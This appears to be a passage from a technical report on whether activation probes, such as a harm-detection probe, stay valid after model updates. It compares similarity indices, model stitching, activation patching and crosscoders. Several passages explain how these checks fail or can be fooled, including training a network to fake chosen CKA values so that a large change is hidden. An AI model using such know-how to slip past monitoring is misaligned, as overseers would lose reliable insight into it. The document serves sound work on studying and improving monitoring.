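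Kornblith and colleagues' main experiment used ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design but different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and only 1.4% to 15.1% with the CCA family. Guessing would give about 10%.

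CKA has no such lead on transformers. In ten translation models with 12 sublayers each, linear CKA found the right sublayer 74% to 96% of the time, depending on where in the sublayer the activations came from. The ranges were 85% to 95% for mean CCA and 87% to 96% for PWCCA.

CKA can still reveal large-scale structure that other tests confirm. Kornblith and colleagues made an image network eight times as deep by repeating its layers, and CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Classifiers trained on each layer's activations stopped improving before the network's halfway point, so the later layers were adding little. CKA also matched layers between networks of different depths. If an update adds or removes layers, it can therefore suggest which new layer a probe should read.

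### Exchanging two concepts leaves the index at 1

Take the earlier two-dimensional example, in which the first coordinate represents harm and the second alarming wording, each as 1 or −1. Suppose an update exchanges the two coordinates. The new table is *Y* = *XR*, where *R* is an orthogonal matrix, and so

*YY*′ = *XRR*′*X*′ = *XX*′.

Every dot product between two texts is unchanged, so CKA and mean CCA are exactly 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. The frozen probe still reads the first coordinate, which now represents alarming wording. It flags "How can I kill a Python process?" but doesn't flag a harmful request in bland words. With equal numbers of all four kinds of request, its AUROC for harm is 0.5.

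*POUR* (2025), which presents a method for making networks unlearn things, describes this invariance as an advantage of CKA, because similarities between inputs are far more stable across random seeds than raw coordinates are. That is a good reason to use CKA on networks with different starting weights. Successive checkpoints share coordinates, however, and a frozen probe depends on them. A tester can compare each text's old and new activations directly, as Tsatsos did with cosines. In the exchange example, the average cosine is 0, which would reveal the problem.

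A high index gives some information about how well a refitted probe can work. If CKA is exactly 1, the new activations are a rotated and rescaled copy of the old ones, so a linear probe on them can rank the reference texts in the same order as the old probe did. As CKA falls below 1, this guarantee weakens quickly for a concept that accounts for little of the variance in the activations.

### How one concept disappears in the average

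Suppose the old activations consist of *d* uncorrelated components in perpendicular directions, and component *i* has a share *p*ᵢ of the total variance. An update replaces component *k* with an unrelated signal of the same variance and leaves the others alone. If there are many texts and both tables are scaled to a total of 1, *X*′*X* and *Y*′*Y* are diagonal with entries *p*ᵢ. *Y*′*X* has the same entries, except for a zero in place *k*. Putting these into the definitions gives

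CKA = 1 − *p*ₖ² / Σ*p*ᵢ²,

Procrustes similarity = 1 − *p*ₖ,

mean CCA = 1 − 1/*d*.

The table applies these formulas to activations in which one component has 50% of the variance and fifty others have 1% each, so Σ*p*ᵢ² is 0.25 + 50 × 0.0001 = 0.255.

| What the update replaces | CKA | Procrustes similarity | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1% component | 0.9996 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| All fifty 1% components | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
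| The 50% component | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

If the concept was in the replaced component, the update has removed it, so the old probe and a refitted one would both perform at chance even though CKA is 0.9996. CKA is still 0.98 when the update replaces 50 of the 51 components.

The two variants of CCA do not solve this. SVCCA with a 99% cut-off keeps 50 of the 51 components, and if it drops the replaced one, the index is 1. PWCCA is closely related to linear regression. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring its correlations and the dot products in its weights gives the share of variance in *X* that a regression on *Y* explains. Here that share falls by *p*ₖ, as Procrustes similarity does.

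Low-variance directions can matter to real probes, as they did in Alpman and Altun's tests. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) gives a neuroscience example of CKA favouring high-variance directions. CKA measured more agreement than an index based on distances between pairs of images in a higher visual area, where a few components dominate, and less in early visual areas, where the structure is finer. The two indices still correlated at 0.91 across brain regions.

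CKA can also fall when the activations have lost no information. Suppose two components have 99% and 1% of the variance, and an update shrinks the first and stretches the second until their shares are reversed. CKA drops to 0.02, although a linear map could restore the old activations perfectly. *Contravariance Theory* proves that CKA can be arbitrarily close to zero even when a linear map fits perfectly.

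### Tests against what networks can do

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked whether the indices respond to changes that affect a network's abilities and stay stable under changes that don't. In one test they deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, one at a time, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. As they deleted components, they also tracked how accurately a linear probe could tell whether a film review was positive. The probe's accuracy began at 80%, and chance was 50%.

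| Index | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Successive checkpoints are usually much more alike than networks trained from different seeds, so the difference between seeds is a loose standard for comparing them. A tester could set a stricter standard from the differences measured across earlier harmless updates. This would flag deletions sooner, but CKA would still give the small components very little weight.

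PWCCA did worst in the opposite test. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA distinguished a change of seed from a change of three layers, while Procrustes distance did so only at a gap of four or five layers.

Ding and colleagues then measured how well each index tracked differences in performance across many models. The table gives the rank correlations for language models. A correlation of 1 means that models further apart on the index always differed more in performance.

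| How the models differed | Performance measured | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training seed and layer | Probe for positive reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Pre-training seed and deleted components | Probe for positive reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
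| Both seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was the most consistent index and usually close to the best. The third row is the most relevant to successive checkpoints, because all 100 models in it descend from one pre-trained BERT. The indices were computed on ordinary sentences but partly tracked how the models handled unusual ones. This is the best evidence that an index can signal a change in behaviour outside the reference texts. A correlation of about 0.5 leaves many exceptions, though, and in the last row none of the indices was very useful.

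### How far CKA can be pushed

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that a single input can destroy the index. Suppose two tables of *n* activations are identical, and one activation in the second table moves further and further away. CKA then approaches

(‖*x*‖² / average ‖*x*‖²) · √*D* / (*n* − 1), with *D* = 1 / Σ*p*ᵢ²,

where *x* is that activation's original position. *D* measures how many dimensions the activations effectively use, which is about 4 in the example with 51 components. With 10,000 inputs and an *x* of average length, the limit is 0.0002, although 9,999 of the inputs have not moved.

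Shifting the activations of a whole group of inputs has a similar effect over shorter distances. Davari and colleagues shifted some of an image classifier's activations without crossing a boundary between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, but a single linear classifier still sorted both the original and the shifted activations with over 90% accuracy. A probe would have kept working after this change, so a low CKA doesn't necessarily mean that a probe has failed.

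They also trained a network to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They could make the first and last layers look alike, or make the grid of CKA values form a picture of a Christmas tree. Accuracy was 85.9% before this training and between 85.3% and 85.7% for the networks whose grids formed pictures. Ordinary training doesn't optimize for chosen CKA values, but someone who controls the update could use this method to hide a large change from a CKA check.

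Davari and colleagues recommend using several indices together and relating each result to the kind of similarity that the index measures. They do not advise abandoning CKA, since these problems may never arise in many applications.

### Later comparisons of the indices

No index has proved clearly best since then. A survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), found little work on whether similar activations go with similar behaviour, and reported that no measure did best throughout one set of tests. *ReSi* (2024) compared 24 measures on six tests, using networks for graphs, language and images. Its stated purpose is to help users choose a measure for a particular domain or architecture, but it did not examine the effects of preprocessing or of each measure's settings.

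Those settings may matter as much as the choice of index. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) applied CKA, Procrustes distance and an index based on pairwise distances to 27 representations, and all three ranked them similarly. Much of this agreement came from the wide gap between trained models and the controls. The indices agreed much less on the 16 representations that were not controls, and CKA changed the order of the trained models most. Comparing two checkpoints of one model is more like comparing these 16, because there is no large gap to dominate the result.

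*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with a functional test in which one network's lower layers feed another's upper layers. It found CKA harder to interpret because its values have no intuitive meaning. CKA could also differ considerably from the functional result on inputs generated so that the lower network represents them in the same way as the ordinary test images.

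### Too few texts make checkpoints look alike

CKA in its basic form is too high when there are few texts and many dimensions. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two unrelated tables of random numbers. If both have *d* columns and *n* rows, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ *d* / (*d* + *n* + 1).

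For tables that have nothing in common, with 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.87 with 600 texts and 0.17 with 20,000. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which reduces the inflation, but a tester can't assume it is negligible.

The correction replaces the quantities in the formula with unbiased estimates, which leave out each text's dot product with itself. The corrected index can range from −1 to 1, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a value near zero means no more agreement than chance would produce. Murphy and colleagues tested ordinary and corrected CKA on brain recordings and image networks. When they shuffled the recordings so that the recordings no longer matched the images, ordinary CKA barely changed, while corrected CKA fell to about zero.

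Two checkpoints can also be checked easily by shuffling the rows of *Y* and recomputing the index, which shows how high it is when the texts no longer correspond. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026), which uses corrected CKA, warns that the correction doesn't remove all statistical bias and that a score of 0.9 doesn't mean 90% of the structure is right.

### CKA on real model updates

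Shire and Kim computed linear CKA for ten of their comparisons, most of them between base models and their instruction-following versions. It was never below 0.855 at any layer.

| Update | Lowest CKA at any layer | False-positive rate of the old probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to its instruction-following version | 0.918 | Rose from 1.01% to 15.12% |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | Multiplied by 3.2 |

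The Llama result is more troubling, because few testers would investigate a CKA of 0.993. Sampling error does not explain the result, because the false-positive rate grew by a factor of 2.5 to 4.7 in 95% of the random splits of the harmless prompts.

Dilution is one likely reason, since the probe reads only one direction out of thousands. Another is centring, because all of these indices subtract each table's mean and so cannot detect a shift that all texts share. Such a shift can still push many harmless prompts over a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim's repairs suggest that shifts caused much of the damage. Across seven updates, recomputing only the means in the probe's standardisation gave about 76% of the improvement from recomputing both the means and the standard deviations. For five of the seven, though, the improvement was too uncertain to give a separate figure.

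A tester can make up for the centring by also recording how far the average activation moved along the probe's direction. But this requires the probe, and a tester who has the probe and some stored harmless prompts can measure the false-positive rate directly.

### What an index can be used for

An index is most useful for detecting broad change. If CKA at some layer falls far below its usual value for harmless updates, the tester has reason to recheck every probe on that layer, including those without labelled examples. A CKA value has no absolute meaning, but the tester can compare it with values from past updates of the same model, computed on the same texts.

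Using CKA, Procrustes similarity and mean CCA together takes little extra computation and gives a rough idea of what changed, provided there are many more texts than dimensions. A low CKA with a high mean CCA suggests that the update rescaled or replaced a few dominant components. A high CKA with a low mean CCA suggests that it changed many small components, which makes probes more likely to fail than CKA alone would indicate.

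A tester tracking a single concept can reduce the dilution by choosing suitable texts. If the replaced component in the earlier example has 20% of the variance in those texts instead of 1%, CKA falls to 0.81 and Procrustes similarity to 0.80. Even then, neither index would change if two concepts were exchanged. To choose such texts, the tester also has to know which ones contain the concept, and can then label them and test the old probe and a refitted one directly.

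## Stitching checkpoints together to test how a concept is used

A probe can show that a network's activations contain a concept, but not that the network uses it. Stitching tests whether it does by using a network's own upper layers as the readout:

1. Choose a layer at which to cut both checkpoints, and freeze all their weights.
2. Run each test input through the lower layers of one checkpoint, the sender.
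3. Pass the activations to the upper layers of the other checkpoint, the receiver, either unchanged or through a trained connecting layer.
4. Compare this hybrid with the two unstitched networks on a task that depends on the concept.
5. Repeat at other layers, and with sender and receiver exchanged.

### Trained connecting layers

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to study whether image networks learn equivalent representations. Networks with different starting weights don't share coordinates, so a stitched network needs a connecting layer, usually an affine map, *Mx* + *c*, with the same *M* and *c* at every position in the image or text. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak successfully stitched networks with very different designs and suggested that all successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

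There are two main ways to fit the connecting layer. Direct matching uses least squares to reproduce the receiver's activations, like the alignment maps described earlier. Task training adjusts *M* and *c* until the hybrid gives the right outputs. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) tried both on image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. With task training, every hybrid reached at least 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching worked at many layers but failed badly at some.

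They also found that CKA, the similarity index, was a poor guide to whether a hybrid worked. As task training improved the hybrid, CKA between the incoming activations and the receiver's own fell. When they stitched a network to itself and penalised high CKA, CKA dropped below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy. CKA can also be high when a hybrid fails, since rotating the activations leaves it at 1 but usually makes them useless to the upper layers.

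### How a connecting layer can mislead

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that training a connecting layer on a task can make two networks look alike even if they represent entirely different information. They trained one network to classify plain coloured images and another to classify grey handwritten digits. Then they joined the colour network's lower layers to the digit network's upper layers, and trained the connecting layer to assign each colour to a digit. The hybrid classified the coloured images perfectly, although none of them contained a digit.

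| Activations sent | Receiver | Hybrid's best accuracy | Receiver's accuracy on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colours | Digit classifier | 100% | 99% |
| Random noise in one cluster per class | Classifier of ImageNet photographs | 100% | 76% |
| ImageNet photographs from ten classes | Birdsong classifier | 88% | 78% |

Smith and colleagues think that these hybrids worked because the activations formed a separate cluster for each class, which the connecting layer could move to wherever the receiver needed it. When they spread out the noise clusters, accuracy fell. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may have failed to find a good map.

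The same could happen with the harm concept. Suppose a new checkpoint represents alarming words but not harm, and all the harmful requests in the stored examples use alarming words. A connecting layer trained on those examples can put the alarming-words value where the old upper layers read the harm value. The hybrid then refuses exactly the stored requests it should.

Some earlier work had also raised doubts. *Model Stitching* (2023) found that layers at very different depths could often be stitched with high accuracy. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested whether stitching would identify each layer of a network as most similar to itself. Task training did so for only 64% of layers in one type of image network and 24% in another, while direct matching did so for 100% in both. They argue that task training tends to produce activations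 that are unlike any the receiver normally gets but still lead to the right answers.

However, direct matching does not fully answer the objection. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* joined a sender that recognised images by a coloured pixel indicating their class to a receiver trained on ordinary images. Even with direct matching, the hybrid agreed closely with the receiver in the deep layers.

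To fix this, the study generates a twin of each training image. The twin starts as random noise, and the method adjusts it until the sender's lower layers represent it almost exactly as they represent the original. The connecting layer then trains on the twins, with the receiver's own responses to them as targets. If the two networks rely on different cues, those responses are mostly unrelated to the original images, so the hybrid fails on real ones. Agreement for the coloured-pixel sender fell to chance under this test. The study covers only image classifiers, and generating twins would be harder for text because words, unlike pixels, can't change gradually.

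*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests a simpler control, which is to stitch from a network with random, untrained weights. If that hybrid also performs well, much of the performance comes from the connecting layer itself.

### Stitching without a connecting layer

Checkpoints from one training run share coordinates, so the tester can pass the activations on unchanged. Nothing in the hybrid is trained on the test task, so it cannot learn a new link between the sender's information and the right answers. But passing activations unchanged also means that coordinate drift can break the hybrid.

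In the network described earlier, the first coordinate represents harm and the second represents alarming words. Its upper layers refuse any request with a positive first coordinate, so it answers the harmless question "How can I kill a Python process?" The table shows what happens to this question after three different updates.

| Update | New network | Old lower layers, new upper layers | New lower layers, old upper layers |
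|---|---|---|---|
| Upper layers now refuse based on the second coordinate | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| First coordinate now represents alarming words | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| The two coordinates swap, and the upper layers now read the second | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |

After the first update, the activations are unchanged, so both the old harm probe and a refitted one still have an AUROC of 1, but the hybrids show that the upper layers now use something else. After the third update, the new network behaves exactly like the old one, but both hybrids fail because their halves use different coordinates. So a failed hybrid alone doesn't show that the concept has changed.

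As with probes, none of these differences would appear on test inputs in which all the harmful requests, and no others, use alarming words.

### Replacing activations at chosen positions

Stitching can show which layers carry a change, but not which part of the text. Activation patching can do both. The tester runs a prompt through one checkpoint, the donor, and saves its activations at a chosen layer. The tester then runs the same prompt through the other checkpoint, the recipient, but overwrites its activations at selected positions with the donor's. If the two checkpoints perform differently, the share of the difference that the patch transfers is

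share = (patched recipient − recipient) / (donor − recipient).

Patching every position at one layer is the same as stitching there without a connecting layer.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, used patching to study how fine-tuning improves a model's ability to track objects. Their prompts described the contents of seven boxes and asked what was in one of them. In Llama-7B, they found that 72 attention heads, which move information between positions, could do the task as well as the whole model. They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions, replacing the output of each remaining head with its average.

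| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

In all four models, the heads passed along the position of the right box in the text. Patching activations from the fine-tuned models' heads into Llama-7B improved its answers, so the original model could use the new activations. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened the existing mechanism. Fine-tuning also added heads to it, since the sets they found directly in the two arithmetic models each contained 175 heads, including most of the original ones.

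### Exchanging a single variable

Patching a whole activation moves everything it contains. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, transfers only one variable, such as a count. The method learns a rotation *Q* for each network that puts the variable into the same few coordinates in both. If *h*₁ is the recipient's activation and *h*₂ the donor's, the patched activation is

*h* = *Q*₁⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*Q*₁*h*₁ + *DQ*₂*h*₂],

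where the diagonal matrix *D* selects the variable's coordinates. The test is whether the recipient then behaves as it should with the donor's value. In the harm example, giving a harmless request the harm value of a harmful one should make the network refuse it.

This test is stricter than stitching with a trained connecting layer. In small networks that had learned to count, Grant found that the method needed about four dimensions to transfer the behaviour, while a stitch worked almost perfectly with two. A stitch replaces the whole activation, so it needs to produce only one workable activation for each outcome. Grant's method replaces only part of the recipient's activation and must still produce the right behaviour with the rest left in place.

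Grant also compared networks trained to reproduce a count, round it or give its remainder after division by four. Each network represented a number, but the numbers did not transfer fully between tasks. In a test with fine-tuned language models of 1.5 billion parameters, transfer worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a nontoxic one. The rotations are trained, though, and Grant warns they may not completely separate the variable from unrelated activity.

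### When a model represents the answer but gives another

The most detailed use of these methods on successive checkpoints is in *Represented but misread*, which Jochen Laubrock published in November 2026. It covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The first task was to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries.

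Laubrock compared probes with the models' own answers, scoring each answer by the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human". The measure of success, *d*′, comes from inverting the earlier formula AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2). It is 0 at chance, negative when the ranking is reversed, and 1 when AUROC is 0.76.

Probes at the position where the answer forms had a median *d*′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. The answers were often near or below chance. Post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons and lowered their *d*′ by an average of 0.34 across model families. But individual results depended heavily on the prompt, and only eight comparisons showed a decline with all three wordings that Laubrock tried.

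In most models with intermediate checkpoints, the change came during supervised fine-tuning. On the textbook summaries, Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at this stage, and OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50. Later stages made little difference. Laubrock then stitched together the base and fine-tuned checkpoints of each of these two models without a connecting layer.

| Lower layers | Upper layers | *d*′, Apertus | *d*′, OLMo 2 |
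|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base (first 8 in Apertus, 16 in OLMo 2) | Fine-tuned | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned (first 8 in Apertus, 6 in OLMo 2) | Base | −0.50 | −0.48 |

Both models have 32 layers, so the early ones were enough to carry the change. But some hybrids did better or worse than both of their parents. Laubrock also tested hybrids of the same checkpoints on a factual task that fine-tuning had barely affected, and they performed much like their parents. Performance on that task was far above chance, so small disturbances may have mattered less. Laubrock warns that stitching shows which weights are enough to carry a difference but doesn't show where the network computes it.

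At layer 16, patching activations between the base and fine-tuned models on the question and answer cue after the text transferred the whole difference in both directions. In Apertus, for example, this patching raised the fine-tuned model to 0.41 and lowered the base model to −0.42. Patching the activations on the text at the same layer had almost no effect. In the lower layers, the activations on the text carried part of the difference in Apertus but none in OLMo 2.

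### Negated statements

The second task was to judge whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Here post-training mostly improved the models' answers. A perfect ranking gave the highest possible *d*′, 4.54. Probes reached it in all six base models and scored at least 4.31 in the final ones. The table gives *d*′ for the models' answers.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
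|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |

The Apertus base model ranked most true statements below false ones, although a probe could separate the two perfectly. A possible reason comes from probes trained on simple statements without "not". In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, these probes ranked false negated statements above true ones, as would happen if they detected whether the city and country matched but not the negation. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly.

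Stitching located the repair in layers 9 to 16 of both models. In OLMo 2, patching only the statement's fine-tuned activations into the base model at layer 12 raised its *d*′ from 0.34 to 2.59 on a subset of the statements. The fine-tuned model scored 3.09, so the patch recovered 82% of the difference. The base model's upper layers could evidently use a better representation of the statement when they received one. In Apertus, patching the statement's activations never recovered more than 23% of the difference, and most of the repair appeared at the positions after the statement.

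The corresponding maximum was 45% in Gemma 3 12B and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. In all four models, the repair came from the positions after the statement from about the middle of the network onward. Post-training can therefore change how a model uses information, how it represents the input, or both, even when a probe scores perfectly throughout.

### Changing the use of a concept on purpose

To test whether training data could produce such a change, Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 judgements of whether news texts were written by humans or AI. One version of the judgements had correct labels and another had random ones.

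| Labels | *d*′ of answers, newspaper segments | *d*′ of answers, chats |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.18 | −0.58 |
| Random | −0.06 | −0.21 |

New probes could still read authorship about as well as in the base model, so correct labels had taught the model to use information it already had. On the chats, however, its answers became worse than chance. They had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a base-model probe for AI-written news, which also ranked the chats the wrong way round. The features that indicate AI authorship in news evidently indicate human authorship in these chats.

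This experiment did not reproduce the decline caused by OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, so the cause of that decline remains uncertain. A search of the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 and Apertus found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge authorship. This is consistent with the idea that post-training improves a judgement when the data include examples of it, but does not prove it.

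### What stitching adds to probes

OLMo 2's results on negated statements show most clearly what a probe can miss. A refitted probe scored perfectly both before and after post-training. In the upper layers, a probe fitted on one checkpoint also worked on the other without loss, once Laubrock had recomputed its standardisation. Neither probe would have shown that the model's answers had gone from weak to nearly perfect.

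Comparing the answers would also have revealed that change. Stitching and patching add evidence about whether the change is in the representation or in how later layers use it. For a harm probe, that evidence could help a tester decide whether to refit the probe or stop treating its score as a sign of what the model will do.

Both methods can detect a change in a concept only if it affects the behaviour being measured on the test inputs. They may miss changes to a concept that the model represents but does not currently act on, such as one that matters only after a rare trigger. A probe can still monitor such a concept, but stitching cannot confirm that the network uses it as before until the tester finds inputs where it affects the output.

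## Following a concept through a long series of checkpoints

A training run can leave dozens of checkpoints, and developers may update a released model many times. Anyone following a concept through such a series has to choose whether to compare each checkpoint with the previous one or with a fixed original.

### Small steps that add up

Suppose a concept's direction turns by ten degrees from each checkpoint to the next. The cosine between neighbouring directions is 0.985, so each change looks small, but nine turns in the same plane bring the direction to a right angle with the original. A probe frozen along the original direction then picks up none of the separation along the new one.

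If the turns go in unrelated directions, each turn of θ multiplies the expected cosine with the original direction by cos θ, so after *n* turns it is (cos θ)^*n*. With ten-degree turns, the expected cosine is 0.87 after nine turns, which corresponds to an angle of 29 degrees, and about 0.5 after 45. The cosine between neighbouring checkpoints is 0.985 whether or not the turns are related, so it doesn't measure how far the concept has moved in total.

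Comparing each checkpoint's direction with the original shows how much it has changed in total, but not when. A low cosine at the last checkpoint could come from one jump or from steady drift, and only the cosines between neighbouring checkpoints distinguish the two. Recording both kinds of cosine takes little extra compute, since the tester has to compute each checkpoint's direction only once.

Labels can drift in the same way. Suppose a tester has no trusted labels and trains each new probe on the labels produced by the previous one. If each new probe changes 1% of the labels, 20 updates can change up to 20% of them, even though the change at each update looks small.

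Chains of alignment maps also accumulate errors. Alpman and Altun tested chains of two Procrustes maps, one from model A to model B and another from B to C, each fitted on its own 600 sentences. On five tasks, the median chain kept 95.7% to 99.9% of the above-chance AUROC of a direct map from A to C. The worst chains kept only 47% on a set of harmful requests and 48% on maths problems. At 47%, a probe that scores 0.95 through the direct map would score 0.71 through the chain.

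These maps linked independently trained models, so the loss per link should be smaller between successive checkpoints. But a series of checkpoints can need many more links. If each extra link removed 4.3% of the remaining above-chance AUROC, the largest median loss, ten extra links would leave 64%. A single map from the newest checkpoint to the original avoids this, as long as someone has kept the original.

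### One dictionary for the whole series

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions are called features, and many respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. Autoencoders trained separately on successive checkpoints learn partly different features and order them arbitrarily, so feature 50 in one has no connection with feature 50 in the next.

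Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a dictionary that covers several layers or models at once, called a crosscoder. If *a*ₜ(*x*) is the activation of input *x* at checkpoint *t*, the strength of feature *i* on that input is

*f*ᵢ(*x*) = max(0, Σₜ *e*ᵢₜ · *a*ₜ(*x*) + *b*ᵢ),

and the crosscoder's approximation of the activation is

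*â*ₜ(*x*) = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢₜ + *c*ₜ.

The vectors *e*ᵢₜ and *d*ᵢₜ are the feature's encoder and decoder for checkpoint *t*, and *b*ᵢ and *c*ₜ are constants. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, but all of them share the strength *f*ᵢ(*x*). Training minimises

Σₜ ‖*a*ₜ(*x*) − *â*ₜ(*x*)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ‖*d*ᵢₜ‖

over many texts. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero.

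A crosscoder can follow coordinate drift without a separate alignment map. If an update moves the representation of harm from the first coordinate to the second, one feature describes both checkpoints, with the decoder (1, 0) before the update and (0, 1) after it.

The decoders' lengths, or norms, also help show when a feature formed. If a checkpoint doesn't contain the feature, a long decoder adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks that decoder towards zero. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is ‖*d*ᵢ₂‖ / (‖*d*ᵢ₁‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ₂‖). It is near 0 for a feature found only in the first, near 1 for one found only in the second, and about 0.5 for one equally strong in both. In a longer series, norms of 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 would suggest that the feature mostly formed between the second and third checkpoints.

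Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. Only four to five thousand features were specific to each model.

### What crosscoders show about pre-training

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia language models, from random weights to the final step, 143,000. Some features were present from the start and gradually decayed. Others began to form around step 1,000, and most of these lasted through more than 60% of the checkpoints. Features that responded to the previous word appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that responded to a repeated sequence mostly appeared after step 10,000.

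Most features also turned sharply at around step 1,000, to a direction nearly perpendicular to their earlier one, and turned slowly after that. A probe fitted before this point would probably fail soon after it, even if the crosscoder tracks the feature throughout. The compute needed to train a crosscoder grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, which limits how precisely it can date such changes.

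A feature can be present without affecting the model's answers. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) therefore estimates how much removing each feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form in sentences that test subject–verb agreement. Its metric, relative indirect effect, is the size of this effect at one checkpoint divided by the sum of its sizes at all the checkpoints compared. The table gives the relative indirect effects of four features of Pythia-1B.

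| Feature responds to | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can miss changes in between. The share of the feature for "man" is nearly the same at both, but it drops almost to zero between them. The model's accuracy on these sentences was about the same at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, yet many of the most important features mattered at only one of those two checkpoints.

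The measure is limited evidence that a feature's role is stable. It doesn't distinguish features that help from features that hurt, so a feature that supports the right verb at one checkpoint and the wrong verb at another can have equal shares at both. The effects are also estimated from gradients rather than measured by removing each feature.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a dictionary to weights instead of activations, which requires no texts. The weights came from 32 checkpoints of each of four models, and specifically from the output matrix, which converts the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the Pythia models, this matrix reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or roughly steps 570 to 1,570. Ge and colleagues' turning point falls in the same window, so the change is less likely to be an artefact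 of either method.

Their results also show that dating a concept by the model's answers can give the wrong checkpoint. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 ranked "is" above "are". When He and colleagues passed the same activation through the final checkpoint's output matrix, "are" ranked higher.

### Features that only look new

The penalty in the crosscoder's loss can make an old feature seem new. Suppose a feature's strengths are already fixed, it doesn't overlap with other features, and its true decoder norm at some checkpoint is *s*. Minimising the loss then gives a fitted norm of

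max(0, *s* − λE[*f*] / 2E[*f*²]),

where E is the average over texts. The penalty subtracts the same amount at every checkpoint. If that amount is 0.1, true norms of 0.05, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 become 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.9. The feature seems to appear at the third checkpoint, although it was present at the first.

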